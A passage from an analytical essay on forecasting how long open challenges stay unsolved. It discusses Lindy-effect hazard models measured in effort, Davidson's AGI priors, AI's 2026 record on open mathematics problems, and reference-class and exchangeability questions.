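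The objection amounts to measuring age in effort-time, meaning the work or computing spent on a challenge instead of the years. The yearly hazard is then a product:

hazard per year = hazard per unit of effort × effort per year

If every 1,000 researcher-years carry a hazard of 2%, a challenge with 500 people working on it has a hazard of 1% a year, and one with 5,000 has a hazard of 10% a year. The chance that a challenge is still open depends only on the total effort so far, and equals exp(−hE), where h is the hazard per unit of effort and E is the total effort.

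If effort doubles every year, half of all the effort ever spent falls in the last year and 97% in the last five. A fifty-year-old challenge has then received only 3% more effort than a five-year-old one, so measured by effort they are practically the same age. But if effort grows by 2% a year, as Hisano and Sornette assumed for mathematics, the last five years hold only 10% of all the effort ever spent, and the fifty-year-old challenge has received between six and seven times as much as the five-year-old one.

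For a forecaster who knows h, a challenge's age adds no information beyond the date. Suppose the hazard was 1% in 2020 and doubled every year, reaching 64% in 2026. Any challenge open at the start of 2020 had a 28% chance of lasting through 2026, whether somebody posed it in 1960 or in 2010. But forecasters rarely know h. They learn about it from how long the challenge has lasted, and this learning is the main source of the Lindy effect. So we need to know whether growing effort can raise the hazard faster than this learning lowers the forecaster's estimate of it.

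### How fast effort has to grow

Ord works this out for a hazard rate of k·t^β. The exponent β says how fast the hazard grows with age t, and k is an unknown scale, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and some maximum K. We can read t^β as the effort per year and k as the hazard per unit of effort. Averaging the survival curves over k gives

S(t) = (1 − e^(−K·G(t))) / (K·G(t)), where G(t) = t^(β+1)/(β + 1)

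When G(t), the total effort up to age t, is large, the exponential term hardly matters and S(t) is close to 1/(K·G(t)), a power law in age with exponent β + 1. The chance that the challenge is still unsolved then halves each time total effort doubles, so the median forecast is that solving it will take as much additional effort as it has already received.

With constant effort, a forty-year-old challenge therefore has a median of 40 more years. If yearly effort grows in proportion to age, the median is 17 years, and if it grows with the cube of age, 8 years. These medians are much shorter but still proportional to age. An eighty-year-old challenge would have twice as long to go in each case, because each doubling of total effort takes longer than the one before. The Lindy effect therefore holds even when everybody knows that the hazard is rising steeply.

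Exponential growth in effort cancels the effect of age, as Ord shows, because total effort then doubles at regular intervals. With each further year of failure, the estimate of k falls by the same percentage that effort rises, so the yearly hazard stays constant. He suggests that human lifespans show no Lindy effect for this reason, since the risk of death rises exponentially in later life. The table gives the median remaining lifetime for a challenge that needs as much further effort as people have spent on it since its declaration.

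| Age now | Constant effort | Effort doubles every 18 years | Effort doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 year | 1 year | 7 months |
| 5 years | 5 years | 4 years | 12 months |
| 50 years | 50 years | 16 years | 12 months |
| 200 years | 200 years | 18 years | 12 months |

Age stops mattering after a few years in the last column, but only after most of a century in the middle one. A forecaster in a slowly growing field should therefore still expect a fifty-year-old challenge to outlast a five-year-old one. Great age doesn't make a challenge more likely to be solved soon in either column. Effort would have to grow faster than exponentially for that to happen, with each doubling quicker than the last.

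### Equal chances for each doubling

Owen Cotton-Barratt reached a similar result by different reasoning in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014). He wanted to compare the value of working on problems such as fusion power or the Goldbach conjecture, where nobody knows even the order of magnitude of the work required. In his model, each problem has a fixed difficulty D. Nothing happens until people have spent D resources on it, and then they solve it.

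A forecaster who is this ignorant should spread the probability for D widely over many orders of magnitude. As a test, Cotton-Barratt suggests that no tenfold range, such as 100 to 1,000 researcher-years, should hold more than about 30% of the probability. His simple approximation treats every doubling between a lowest plausible difficulty x and a highest y as equally likely to contain D. The chance of success by the time people have spent z is then

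log(z/x) / log(y/x)

If D could lie anywhere from 1 to a million researcher-years, the range covers about twenty doublings. Each doubling has a 5% chance of bringing success, so going from 10 to 20 researcher-years is as likely to bring success as going from 100,000 to 200,000.

Those are the chances before anyone starts. After 1,000 researcher-years without success, half the doublings have passed, and each of the remaining ten has a 10% chance of success. After about 30,000 researcher-years, the next doubling has a 20% chance, and the last, if reached, is certain to succeed. A fixed upper limit therefore makes success in the next doubling look more likely as people approach the limit. That is sensible if there is a slow but sure method, such as checking a known number of cases, but for most challenges the limit is a guess. Cotton-Barratt also considers a Pareto distribution for D, which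 has no upper limit and gives the next doubling the same chance of success however many have already failed.

If a challenge has a 20% chance of being solved each time effort doubles, its yearly chance depends on how fast effort grows. If effort doubles every 18 years, the yearly chance of a solution is 1 − 0.8^(1/18), or 1.2%, and the half-life is 56 years. If effort doubles every six months, the yearly chance is 1 − 0.8², or 36%, and the half-life is 19 months. Neither forecast depends on the challenge's age. Two people who agree on how hard a challenge is can therefore give thirtyfold different chances of a solution next year, only because they disagree about how fast effort is growing.

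By the same reasoning, steady growth in effort and a wide spread of difficulties should produce a nearly constant hazard, which makes the one measured for mathematical conjectures look less like a coincidence. At 2% growth, effort doubles every 35 years, so the measured hazards of 0.59% and 1% a year correspond to a 19% and 30% chance of a conjecture being solved during each doubling. The match is imperfect if only the work done since a conjecture was posed counts, because a twenty-year-old conjecture should then have about twice the yearly hazard of a fifty-year-old one. If earlier mathematics also counts, because it produced the tools, the hazard should be constant from the start. The records are too sparse to show which assumption is right.

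This all assumes that the challenge is possible. When a reader raised this point, Cotton-Barratt replied that the model gives the chance of success only on that condition. He advised multiplying the result by one's current estimate of the probability that the challenge is possible.

### A forecast that counted effort

The most thorough attempt to use effort-time for an AI challenge is Davidson's 2021 forecast of AGI. He imagined someone who had been isolated since 1956 and had received only yearly figures on the resources going into AI and the news that AGI had not arrived. He then asked what probability that person should give to AGI arriving by the end of 2036.

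The model's four inputs are the chance of success on the first trial, the number of virtual successes, the starting date and the definition of a trial. A trial can be a calendar year, a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far, or a 1% increase in the computing used for the largest AI system so far.

Davidson counts percentage increases because of a standard model of research in economics. If A is the level of technology and L the number of researchers, then

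dA/dt = δ · L · A^φ

where δ is a constant, and φ says whether earlier progress makes further progress easier or harder. As long as φ is below 1, A grows as a power of the total researcher-years. Every 1% added to that total then raises A by the same percentage, and he assumes that each such rise has the same unknown chance of leading to AGI. If the number of researchers grows exponentially, the number of trials each year is constant. Counting calendar years is thus already a way of counting effort, for a field that grows at a normal rate.

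He took the normal rate to be 4.3% a year, the growth of research staff in the United States from 1930 to 2014. AI was growing at about 11%, so each calendar year counted as roughly 2.6 years' worth of trials. This raised his central estimate for 2036 from 4% to 8%.

Davidson had to convert computing into an equivalent amount of research before he could include it. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given score in image recognition by a factor of 44 in seven years. Total researcher-years had doubled about once in that time, so he treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computing. As a check, he tried a version of the equal-chances model in which AGI had an 80% chance of needing between 10²¹ operations, roughly what a brain performs in two weeks, and 10⁴¹, an estimate for the whole of animal evolution. The 80% was spread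 evenly, so each factor of ten had a 4% chance, and the other 20% was set aside for even higher amounts.

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computing | 2% | 15% | 22% |

His overall estimate was about 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%. It gave 30% of the initial weight to each definition and 10% to the possibility that AGI can't be built. In this model, measuring time by effort instead of calendar years can nearly quadruple the estimated chance, though it hardly changes the pessimistic estimates.

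One objection shows why years need weighting. People have wanted to automate their work since ancient times, so the count of failed years could start in 5000 BC. With a first-trial chance of 1 in 300, nearly 7,000 failed years would lower the forecast for 2036 to 0.2%. Davidson replied by weighting each year by the world's population, economic growth or technological progress, which reduces the 7,000 years to between 139 and 220 trials and brings the forecast back to about 3%.

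The model also makes AGI most likely in the first year of research, which is odd. To address this, Davidson tried a version in which AGI requires several independent achievements. The yearly chance then starts near zero, rises for some decades and later slowly declines. If he holds the chance of success in the first century fixed, the forecast for 2036 is slightly higher, because the probability removed from the early years moves to later years in that century.

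Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) lists other weaknesses. The model ignores evidence about how close current systems are to AGI, so when it was published it probably gave too high a chance of AGI in the near future. It also gives much the same answer for slightly easier or harder definitions of AGI. Davidson accepted that the result was only a starting point, which people should adjust for what they know about the technology. That is a fair defence, but most people argue about the things he left out.

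### What happened to the inputs

Computing grew far faster than in his slower scenario. In 2020 the largest training run, for the language model GPT-3, used about 3 × 10²³ operations and cost $4.6 million. In the slower scenario, spending would reach $100 million by 2036 and computing would become a hundred times cheaper, which together would allow 2,200 times as many operations. By 2025 the training of Grok 4 had used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI, already a 1,700-fold increase. In the faster scenario, spending would reach $100 billion, and the number of operations would grow about two-million-fold. The largest runs would reach that level in 2029 if they kept growing fivefold a year, the rate reported in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

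In the equal-chances version, the computing added between GPT-3 and Grok 4 had about a 14% chance of producing AGI. That is almost as much as the 15% this version gave for the entire sixteen years to 2036 in the slower scenario. Since AGI didn't arrive, the chance for the next factor of ten rises a little, from 4.4% to 5.2%. With computing growing fivefold a year, this is about 3.6% a year, compared with roughly 1% a year in the original slower scenario. The yearly chance more than tripled because effort grew faster, with no change in the assumptions about how hard AGI is.

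Counting researchers has become harder because AI systems now do some of the research. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, examined this in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports METR's main estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution probably explained most of the change. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and researchers at both organisations were quite unsure how to interpret it.

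If the speed-up continues to grow, effort will rise faster than exponentially, and remaining lifetimes should shrink for challenges of every age. If each doubling of effort brings a 20% chance of solving a challenge, a fall in the doubling time from six months to three would raise the yearly chance from 36% to 59%. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson wrote that AI was already much better at AI research than he had realised and was improving faster. He now expects AI research to be fully automated sooner. But he still thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could slow progress later, and he considers a self-sustaining acceleration far from inevitable.

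### Which growth rate?

The exponential growth that cancels the Lindy effect has lasted for years in AI. Epoch AI finds that training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because developers spent more. But different measures of effort grow at very different speeds. In the table, the chance for each doubling stays at 20% and only the measure changes. The first rate comes from Hisano and Sornette, the second from the figures Davidson used, and the rest from Epoch AI.

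| Measure of effort | Doubling time | Share of the total in the last five years | Yearly chance of a solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians | 35 years | 10% | 0.6% |
| Published AI papers, up to 2019 | 6.4 years | 42% | 3% |
| AI computing that a fixed budget buys | 1.7 years | 86% | 12% |
| Computing power of AI chips sold | 9 months | 99% | 26% |
| Computing for the largest training runs | 5.2 months | more than 99.9% | 40% |

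These growth rates may not last, either. Sales of AI computing power grew about sixfold in 2023 and have grown 2.5-fold a year since. Training runs have also been getting longer, and Epoch AI expects them to reach about nine months, the longest that makes economic sense, by around 2027. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth. If nothing replaces them, growth would fall from 5-fold to about 3.6-fold a year, and the yearly chance in the last row would fall from 40% to 34%. That drop is small compared with the differences between rows.

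One can also measure what AI models can do, rather than what goes into them. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold a year, on tasks that mostly involve software. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

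This suggests a forecast that doesn't depend on a challenge's age. A software challenge that would take a skilled person 2,000 hours, about a working year, is a little over six doublings beyond 27 hours, so models should have an even chance at it in about 22 months.

The doubling time is fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would change the 22-month figure by about four months. Multiplying the human time by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 minutes and of 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30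 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time, so the assumption of even steps is more reasonable for long tasks.

A more serious problem is that the tasks may be unlike the challenges people care about. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons projected from METR's data with figures on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam finds that the gap is widening, but even if it stayed at a factor of 33, or about five doublings, forecasts for that kind of work would be a year and a half too early.

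Models also lag behind in judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff found none of them useful. Epoch AI likewise found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can train on the result. A challenge to prove a theorem may therefore be ageing much faster in effort-time than a challenge to win a football match with robots, even if both were declared on the same day.

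We usually don't know how long a human would need to settle an open conjecture, because no human has done it. A forecaster must then go back to estimating difficulty from past failures, and decide how much weight to give human work. If a century of work by mathematicians counts for more than everything AI has yet done on a conjecture, an old conjecture is still much older than a new one when age is measured by effort, however fast computing grows.

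### Effort on one challenge

The effort on a particular challenge may grow more slowly than total AI computing. The leading laboratories probably hold less than half of that computing, as Epoch AI notes, and they use much of theirs for customers. A small share doesn't weaken the argument if it is constant, because 1% of a total that doubles every six months also doubles every six months. But a shrinking share does weaken it. For example, if computing grows fivefold in a year while the number of challenges that people try doubles, each gets only 2.5 times as much effort as before.

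General-purpose models weaken this reply, though. Developers can train a model once and try it on many challenges, which spreads the cost of training across all of them. When a program can check the answers, another attempt may cost very little. A contest for football robots is different because somebody has to build and repair the robots.

Diminishing returns are another reason for doubt, but they don't necessarily bring the Lindy effect back. The models with equal chances for each doubling already include them, because the second thousand researcher-years are worth less than the first. People working in parallel may also duplicate each other's work. If effective effort grows only as the square root of the number of people, a doubling time of six months becomes twelve, and the yearly chance falls from 36% to 20% but still doesn't depend on age.

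A challenge's age again lowers its estimated chance of being solved in the next year if the chance of success per doubling of effort is uncertain. The yearly figure of 36% assumed that the chance per doubling was known to be 20%. If a forecaster instead starts with an estimate of 20% and updates it by Davidson's rule, with one virtual success, the estimate falls to 1 in 15 after ten failed doublings. At two doublings a year, this takes five years, and the yearly chance drops from 33% to 12.5%.

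This differs slightly from the old Lindy effect, because challenges of very different ages can get nearly the same forecast. Suppose effort doubles every year and two challenges are still open, one fifty years old and one five. The younger one withstood more effort in its first year than the older one did in its first four decades, and both have now faced nearly the same total. A forecaster who began with the same beliefs about how much effort each would take should now give both nearly the same forecast. That forecast grows more pessimistic each year. Following one challenge over time would reveal this change, but comparing old and young challenges on a single date would not.

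People may also abandon a challenge as it ages. Suppose the hazard starts at 10% a year and the effort on a challenge halves every five years. The total hazard over all future time is then 0.72, so the challenge has a 49% chance of never being solved, even if it is no harder than others that were solved quickly. Ord notes that whenever the total hazard stays below some limit, a thing has a real chance of lasting forever, and that this chance grows the longer it has lasted.

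If the field doubles its effort every five years while the share of that effort going to an old challenge halves every five years, the two cancel and the yearly hazard is constant. If the share falls faster than the field grows, the hazard falls with age and the Lindy effect returns. Nobody has recorded the share for most challenges, so we can't tell from the field's growth alone which of these happened.

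If old problems have lasted only because they were neglected, a new model run on a whole list of problems should solve them about as often as young ones. If they have lasted because they were hard, and the earlier work on them was substantial compared with what the model adds, the model should solve them less often.

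## Did older problems hold out longer when AI began to solve them?

AI systems solved so many well-known math problems in 2026 that the year was nearly a test of one new kind of solver on a whole list of problems. djbinder counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as solved within six months. That is more than mathematicians solved in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025, when they never solved more than four in a year.

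The ranking is based on how often papers mention a problem, and the top 100 changes over time. Counting mentions favours large fields, but it also selects problems that many mathematicians know about, so few of the hundred can have stayed open only because nobody had tried them.

### From under 1% to 77% a year

If about 100 such problems were open at any time, the two periods give these hazard rates:

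1992 to 2025: at most 31/(34 × 100) = 0.009, or 0.9% a year

the last six months: −ln(0.68)/0.5 = 0.77, or 77% a year

The first figure is close to the 1% that Hisano and Sornette found for older conjectures. The second is a continuous rate, at which 54 of the 100 problems would be solved in a year, not 77. The half-life would be 11 months instead of 76 years.

The conversion assumes a steady rate over the six months, although many of the solutions arrived in batches. It also assumes that the 32 solved problems were no easier than the other 68. If they were easier, models would have to improve to solve the rest at 77% a year. If some problems entered the top 100 because people were discussing their solutions, the 77% estimate is too high.

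Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026) quotes figures from the same analysis for the top 300 problems. In 2026, 95 of them were resolved, 88 by AI systems or people working with them and seven by people without AI. Seven solutions in eleven months is a hazard of a little under 3% a year, so nearly all of the rise came from AI. The best-known problems were no less likely to be resolved than the others. At least 32 of the top 100 were resolved, which leaves at most 63 of the next 200, or 31.5%.

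The date therefore mattered more than a problem's age could have under Gott's rule. By that rule, a problem that has been open for ten years is about 17 times as likely to be solved in the next year as one that has been open for 167 years. The rate at which the remaining top 100 problems were solved rose by a factor of about 85 between the two periods.

### What forecasters expected

Forecasters who could use any information did not predict this either. On the forecasting site Metaculus, isinlor (2020) asked *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, referring to the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems, six of which were then open. In November 2025 the forecast was 38%. On related questions, 61 forecasters expected the next solution to any of the six in September 2031, with a range from October 2028 to February 2036. A group of 21 expected the Riemann hypothesis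 to be solved in December 2059 and P versus NP in September 2072.

Williams reports that OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. That was five years before the median forecast and two years before the early end of the range. The Riemann hypothesis was resolved 33 years before its median forecast. Metaculus may record later dates if its rules require publication or a prize, but both medians would still be too late even with a two-year delay.

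The two forecasts were at least consistent with each other. For the Riemann hypothesis, a median 34 years away implies a constant hazard of about 2% a year. For the first of six problems to be solved, a median just under six years away implies 12% a year for the group, or 2% for each problem. The forecasters were already assuming about twice the historical rate. The six problems weren't independent, since one new model could attempt them all. If they had been, a 2% hazard for each would have given only a 0.6% chance of two or more solutions within a year.

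They also expected the Riemann hypothesis, then 166 years old, to be solved before P versus NP, which was 54. Gott's rule would have predicted the opposite order, with median solution dates of about 2079 for P versus NP and 2191 for the Riemann hypothesis.

Forecasters revised their dates for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis during 2026. In October, OpenAI proved a weaker form of it. The full hypothesis puts all the important zeros of a certain function on one vertical line, at ½, and OpenAI showed that none lies to the right of ⅞. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026) reports in *翻完OpenAI的722篇数学手稿，我们挑出了最重的30道名题* that the proof came with a computer-checked version. Yet a week before the full proof, forecasters still expected it in 2035, according to a post by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That date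 was 24 years earlier than the forecast from a year before, but still nine years away.

### Old problems among the solved

Like the Riemann hypothesis and the Jacobian conjecture, Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture was an old problem that was resolved. It concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and it lasted 80 years.

A list of solved problems can't show that AI solves old problems as easily as recent ones. Suppose AI systems tried 40 problems more than eighty years old and solved four, and tried 400 recent ones and solved 200. Their success rate would be 10% on the old problems and 50% on the recent ones. The four solutions to old problems would still get most of the attention, because old problems that people remember tend to be famous. To compare success rates, we also need the ages of the problems that AI tried and failed to solve.

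Choosing a problem in advance avoids selective reporting. Yudkowsky argues that people could reasonably ask whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it, until it solved the Riemann hypothesis, which people had long named as a warning sign. His example answers that concern well, but we can't learn from one problem, however well chosen, whether AI solves old problems less often than new ones.

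The Millennium problems are a slightly larger set that somebody fixed in advance. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) describes the Riemann hypothesis as the "most classical and compelling" of them. These six were open at the start of 2026:

| Problem | Posed | In early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | Proved |
| Navier–Stokes | 1934 | Solved |
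| Hodge conjecture | 1950 | Open |
| Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture | 1960s | Open |
| P versus NP | 1971 | Open |
| Yang–Mills and the mass gap | 2000 | Mass gap open |

The two oldest problems were solved first, the opposite of the Lindy effect. This isn't strong evidence, because it would happen by chance one time in fifteen if age made no difference. The result also depends on dating Navier–Stokes from a 1934 paper by Jean Leray. If it were dated from the institute's exact wording in 2000, it would be one of the youngest problems.

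### Lists that include the failures

OpenAI ran the largest trial with a known number of attempts. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them in October. About 63% of these results were full solutions and another 27% covered special cases, so the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried and made some progress on 9%. The success rate in OpenAI's earlier announcement was 45%, so the rate depends heavily on which problems people choose.

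ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by importance, based on language models' comparisons of pairs of problems. The 372 include 90 of these 500. If all 500 were among the 4,000, the model got results on 18% of them and 8% of the rest. If some weren't, its success rate on the important problems was above 18%. The higher rate is surprising if important problems have had more human effort and should be harder. Part of the reason may be that they have more special cases in which to make progress.

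Testing the effect of age, rather than importance, would require knowing when all 4,000 problems were posed, including the roughly 3,600 on which the model made no progress. No one seems to have published a comparison of AI success rates by the year a problem was posed, for this list or any other.

Data from a survey of mathematics papers allow a rough answer. In *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, Jin, Ke and Sui (2026) collected 32,944 papers posted between 1 March and 20 August 2026 and used a language model to find those whose authors disclosed using AI. In 1,712 papers, AI had contributed to the mathematics itself. These papers named open problems 717 times, and in 510 of those cases the authors described the problem as fully resolved.

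The year posed was available for 329 of the 717 records. Of these, 68 were from before 1990. The survey also lists the 50 oldest resolved problems, and all 50 are from before 1990, which allows this comparison:

| Year posed | Records | Fully resolved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1990 | 68 | At least 50 | At least 74% |
| 1990 or later, or unknown | 649 | At most 460 | At most 71% |

The older problems did no worse, although there are only 68 of them, so their share has a margin of error of about ten points. A few entries shouldn't have been included. The oldest, from 1913, is the Ramanujan–Nagell theorem, which Trygve Nagell proved in the 1940s, and another is a well-known theorem of Alexander Grothendieck. Removing both lowers the older problems' share to 73%.

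The more serious problem is that these shares count only attempts described in papers, so they aren't success rates. Someone whose AI system gets nowhere on a conjecture from the 1930s usually won't write a paper about it. If AI solved one in a hundred old problems and one in five newer ones, and people wrote papers mainly about the solutions, both shares could still be about 70%. So the table shows only that when a paper discusses an old problem, it reports a full solution about as often as for other problems.

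Papers in the survey mostly concern young problems. Only 92 of the 329 dated records, or 28%, concern problems from before 2000, and 36 concern problems from 2026. At Hisano and Sornette's rates, 46% of all open conjectures would be from before 2000. The difference could mean that AI does worse on old problems, or just that mathematicians tend to try it on questions from their current work.

Among the resolved problems in Jin and colleagues' data, 15 of the 50 oldest (30%) ended in a disproof, compared with 166 of the other 460 (36%). The oldest problems should have the higher share if old conjectures tend to stay open because they are false and mathematicians spend most of their time trying to prove them. In djbinder's top 300, counterexamples made up only about a fifth of AI's results, slightly less than their share of human results over the past decade.

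### Neglected or resistant?

If AI solves a question that Erdős asked in 1961 but that people have seriously worked on for only a few weeks, we learn that the question was neglected, and hardly anything about whether problems that people have tried hard to solve tend to stay unsolved.

Erdős's problems make up a large part of the early record. They account for at least 14 of the 50 oldest resolved problems in Jin and colleagues' survey, and Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes answers to them as AI's greatest successes in mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, write that many of those AI solved were obscure. Mathematicians had forgotten them until Bloom's website made them popular, and the solutions were simple changes to well-known methods. Important exceptions include the unit distance conjecture, on which mathematicians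 had written many papers.

An earlier trial used every Erdős statement that volunteers had by then translated into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. An AI agent tried all 353 statements and resolved nine. Those nine came from seven problems, four of which the agent unambiguously resolved. Because the list depended on what people had translated, it included both neglected problems and resistant ones, and a comparison by age would not have separated them.

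Bloom tried to remove the neglected problems. From the 652 still open on his site in August 2026, he chose 68 conjectures that he considered especially interesting and difficult. A human solution to any of them would have been worth a paper in a leading journal, and most had received much attention in recent decades. Five AI models each had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to produce a proof or disproof in Lean.

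GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 problems (3%), and the other four models resolved none. This may understate what the models could do, because a model can find a correct argument but fail to translate it into Lean. The 3% is far below the 32% for the most-discussed problems, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the 32% includes the work of stronger unreleased models, with human help and no fixed budget.

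With more attempts and larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra resolved five problems. One was the first problem on Bloom's site, which Erdős posed in 1931 and which was probably the oldest of his problems still open. The problem is to find how small the largest of n whole numbers can be if no two groups of them have the same sum. The first n powers of two (1, 2, 4 and so on) have this property, and the largest of them is half of 2ⁿ. Mathematicians had found sets whose largest number was only 22% of 2ⁿ, but Erdős conjectured that it could never fall below some fixed percentage above zero. The model proved that no such percentage exists.

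If age made no difference, the oldest of the 68 conjectures would have had about a 7% chance of being among the five solved. Its solution is slight evidence against the idea that older problems are harder for AI, as is the order in which the Millennium problems were solved. A proper test would use the dates of all 68 conjectures, and even then five solutions would be too few.

### Trying the same problem again

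Adamczewski and Bloom ran the same model several times on many of the conjectures. These extra attempts resemble the repeated experiments that Ord suggested, because each new copy of the model starts afresh, whereas a mathematician can't forget a failed attempt.

| Conjecture | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| #74 | 6 of 6 |
| #126 | 4 of 4 |
| #1 | 2 of 4 |
| #548 | 1 of 3 |
| #571 | 1 of 3 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 |

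The model succeeded in 14 of these 192 attempts, or 7%. If every attempt carried a 7% chance of success, the model would almost certainly not have solved any conjecture six times out of six. The conjectures therefore differed greatly in difficulty for this model, even though Bloom had chosen all of them for being hard.

As in the mixtures of easy and hard challenges, the conjectures that survive a first attempt should be harder on average. The first attempt at each of the 68 conjectures solved three, counting one that went over budget. About 120 further attempts on the rest, often with larger budgets, solved two more. The success rate fell from 4.4% to 1.7%, as it would under a Lindy effect measured in attempts instead of years. With so few solutions, chance could easily explain this drop, but it could not easily explain the differences between conjectures.

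These failures are also better evidence about the same model's next attempt than about the next model. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of results from the October release, includes a proof that five colours are not enough to colour the plane if points one unit apart must have different colours. The proof settles another of Bloom's 68 conjectures by showing that the smallest number of colours is not exactly five.

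A list with enough solutions to test the effect of age may already exist. In *TCS500 benchmark*, Koucký and Rozhoň collect problems in theoretical computer science that were open on 1 January 2026 and record the earliest public solution they can find for each. If somebody added the year each problem was posed and an estimate of how much work people had done on it, older and younger problems would be easy to compare. With 250 problems in each group, success rates of 10% for the older ones and 20% for the younger ones would differ by about three standard errors. The main risk is that authors who choose problems after some have been solved may remember the solved ones more easily, especially if they are old and famous.

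## Are past challenges alike enough to be pooled?

Anyone who applies the hazard rate of past conjectures or contests to a new challenge assumes that the old ones resemble it closely enough for their record to be relevant. Statisticians call the exact form of this assumption exchangeability. Bruno de Finetti developed the idea in *La prévision* (1937) and other work.

Cases are exchangeable for a forecaster if swapping their labels would leave every probability unchanged. Suppose somebody writes the lifetimes of twelve contests on cards, without names or dates. If learning which card belongs to which contest wouldn't change the forecast for a thirteenth, the contests are exchangeable for that forecaster. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, use the example of drawing balls from an urn with an unknown mix of colours. The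 order of the draws doesn't matter, but each draw helps predict the next because it is evidence about the mix.

De Finetti proved that if such a sequence could continue forever, the forecaster must be reasoning as if every case came independently from a single unknown distribution. For lifetimes T₁ to Tₙ, this means

P(T₁ > t₁, …, Tₙ > tₙ) = ∫ S(t₁) × … × S(tₙ) dπ(S)

where π is the weight that the forecaster gives to each possible survival curve S. Past lifetimes change these weights, and the new challenge is then one more draw from the same curve.

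If the contests are exchangeable, they give a rough forecast without any formula for the curve. A new contest ranked by lifetime along with twelve of the thirteen declared contests (leaving out ARC-AGI-3, which is too young) is equally likely to take any of the thirteen places. The sixth-shortest of the twelve lasted 6 years and the ninth-shortest lasted 17, so the new contest has about a 6 in 13 chance of lasting no more than 6 years and about a 9 in 13 chance of lasting no more than 17.

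Fortini and Petrone point out that exchangeability describes what a forecaster knows, not a physical property of the cases. According to *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic* (2016), de Finetti considered it a personal judgement, not a requirement of rationality, so two sensible people can disagree about it. But it is hard to defend for these contests, because the four oldest of the twelve also lasted the longest. If the date of declaration were unrelated to how long a contest lasted, the chance of this would be 1 in 495.

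### One challenge, three forecasts

A forecaster could use only the past contests most like the new one. But a challenge can resemble different contests in different ways. RoboCup's challenge, to beat the football World Cup holders with humanoid robots, could be grouped with contests from before 2000 or with contests for robots. The table shows the forecast from each class if the hazard is constant within the class and RoboCup's own record is left out.

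| Class | Record | Hazard rate | Chance of a solution within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All declared contests | 10 solved in 117 years | 9% a year | 57% |
| Declared before 2000 | 2 solved in 76 years | 3% a year | 23% |
| Contests for robots | 2 solved in 4.5 years | 44% a year | 99% |

Deciding which past challenges to pool is a reference-class problem. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, define it as the case where something belongs to two classes with different rates and neither class contains the other. In one of their examples, only 10 of the 1,000 people at a rodeo have paid. One attendee, Alfred, is a former Boy Scout and a Canadian. Nine of the ten former scouts there paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. The chance that Alfred didn't pay is therefore 99%, 10% or 33%, depending on whether he is counted as an attendee, a former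 scout or a Canadian. Nobody else at the rodeo is both a former scout and a Canadian, so there is no record for the class that fits him best. Similarly, RoboCup is the only robot contest on the list from before 2000, so there are no others in that class to compare it with.

Narrower classes contain more similar cases but fewer of them. The record alone doesn't settle how narrow a class should be, but other knowledge can help. The robot class consists of two driving contests, one in the desert and one in a city, that the US defence agency DARPA expected to finish within a few years, whereas RoboCup's founders gave themselves until 2050. This difference is a good reason to reject the 99% figure, but it doesn't show whether 23% or 57% is better.

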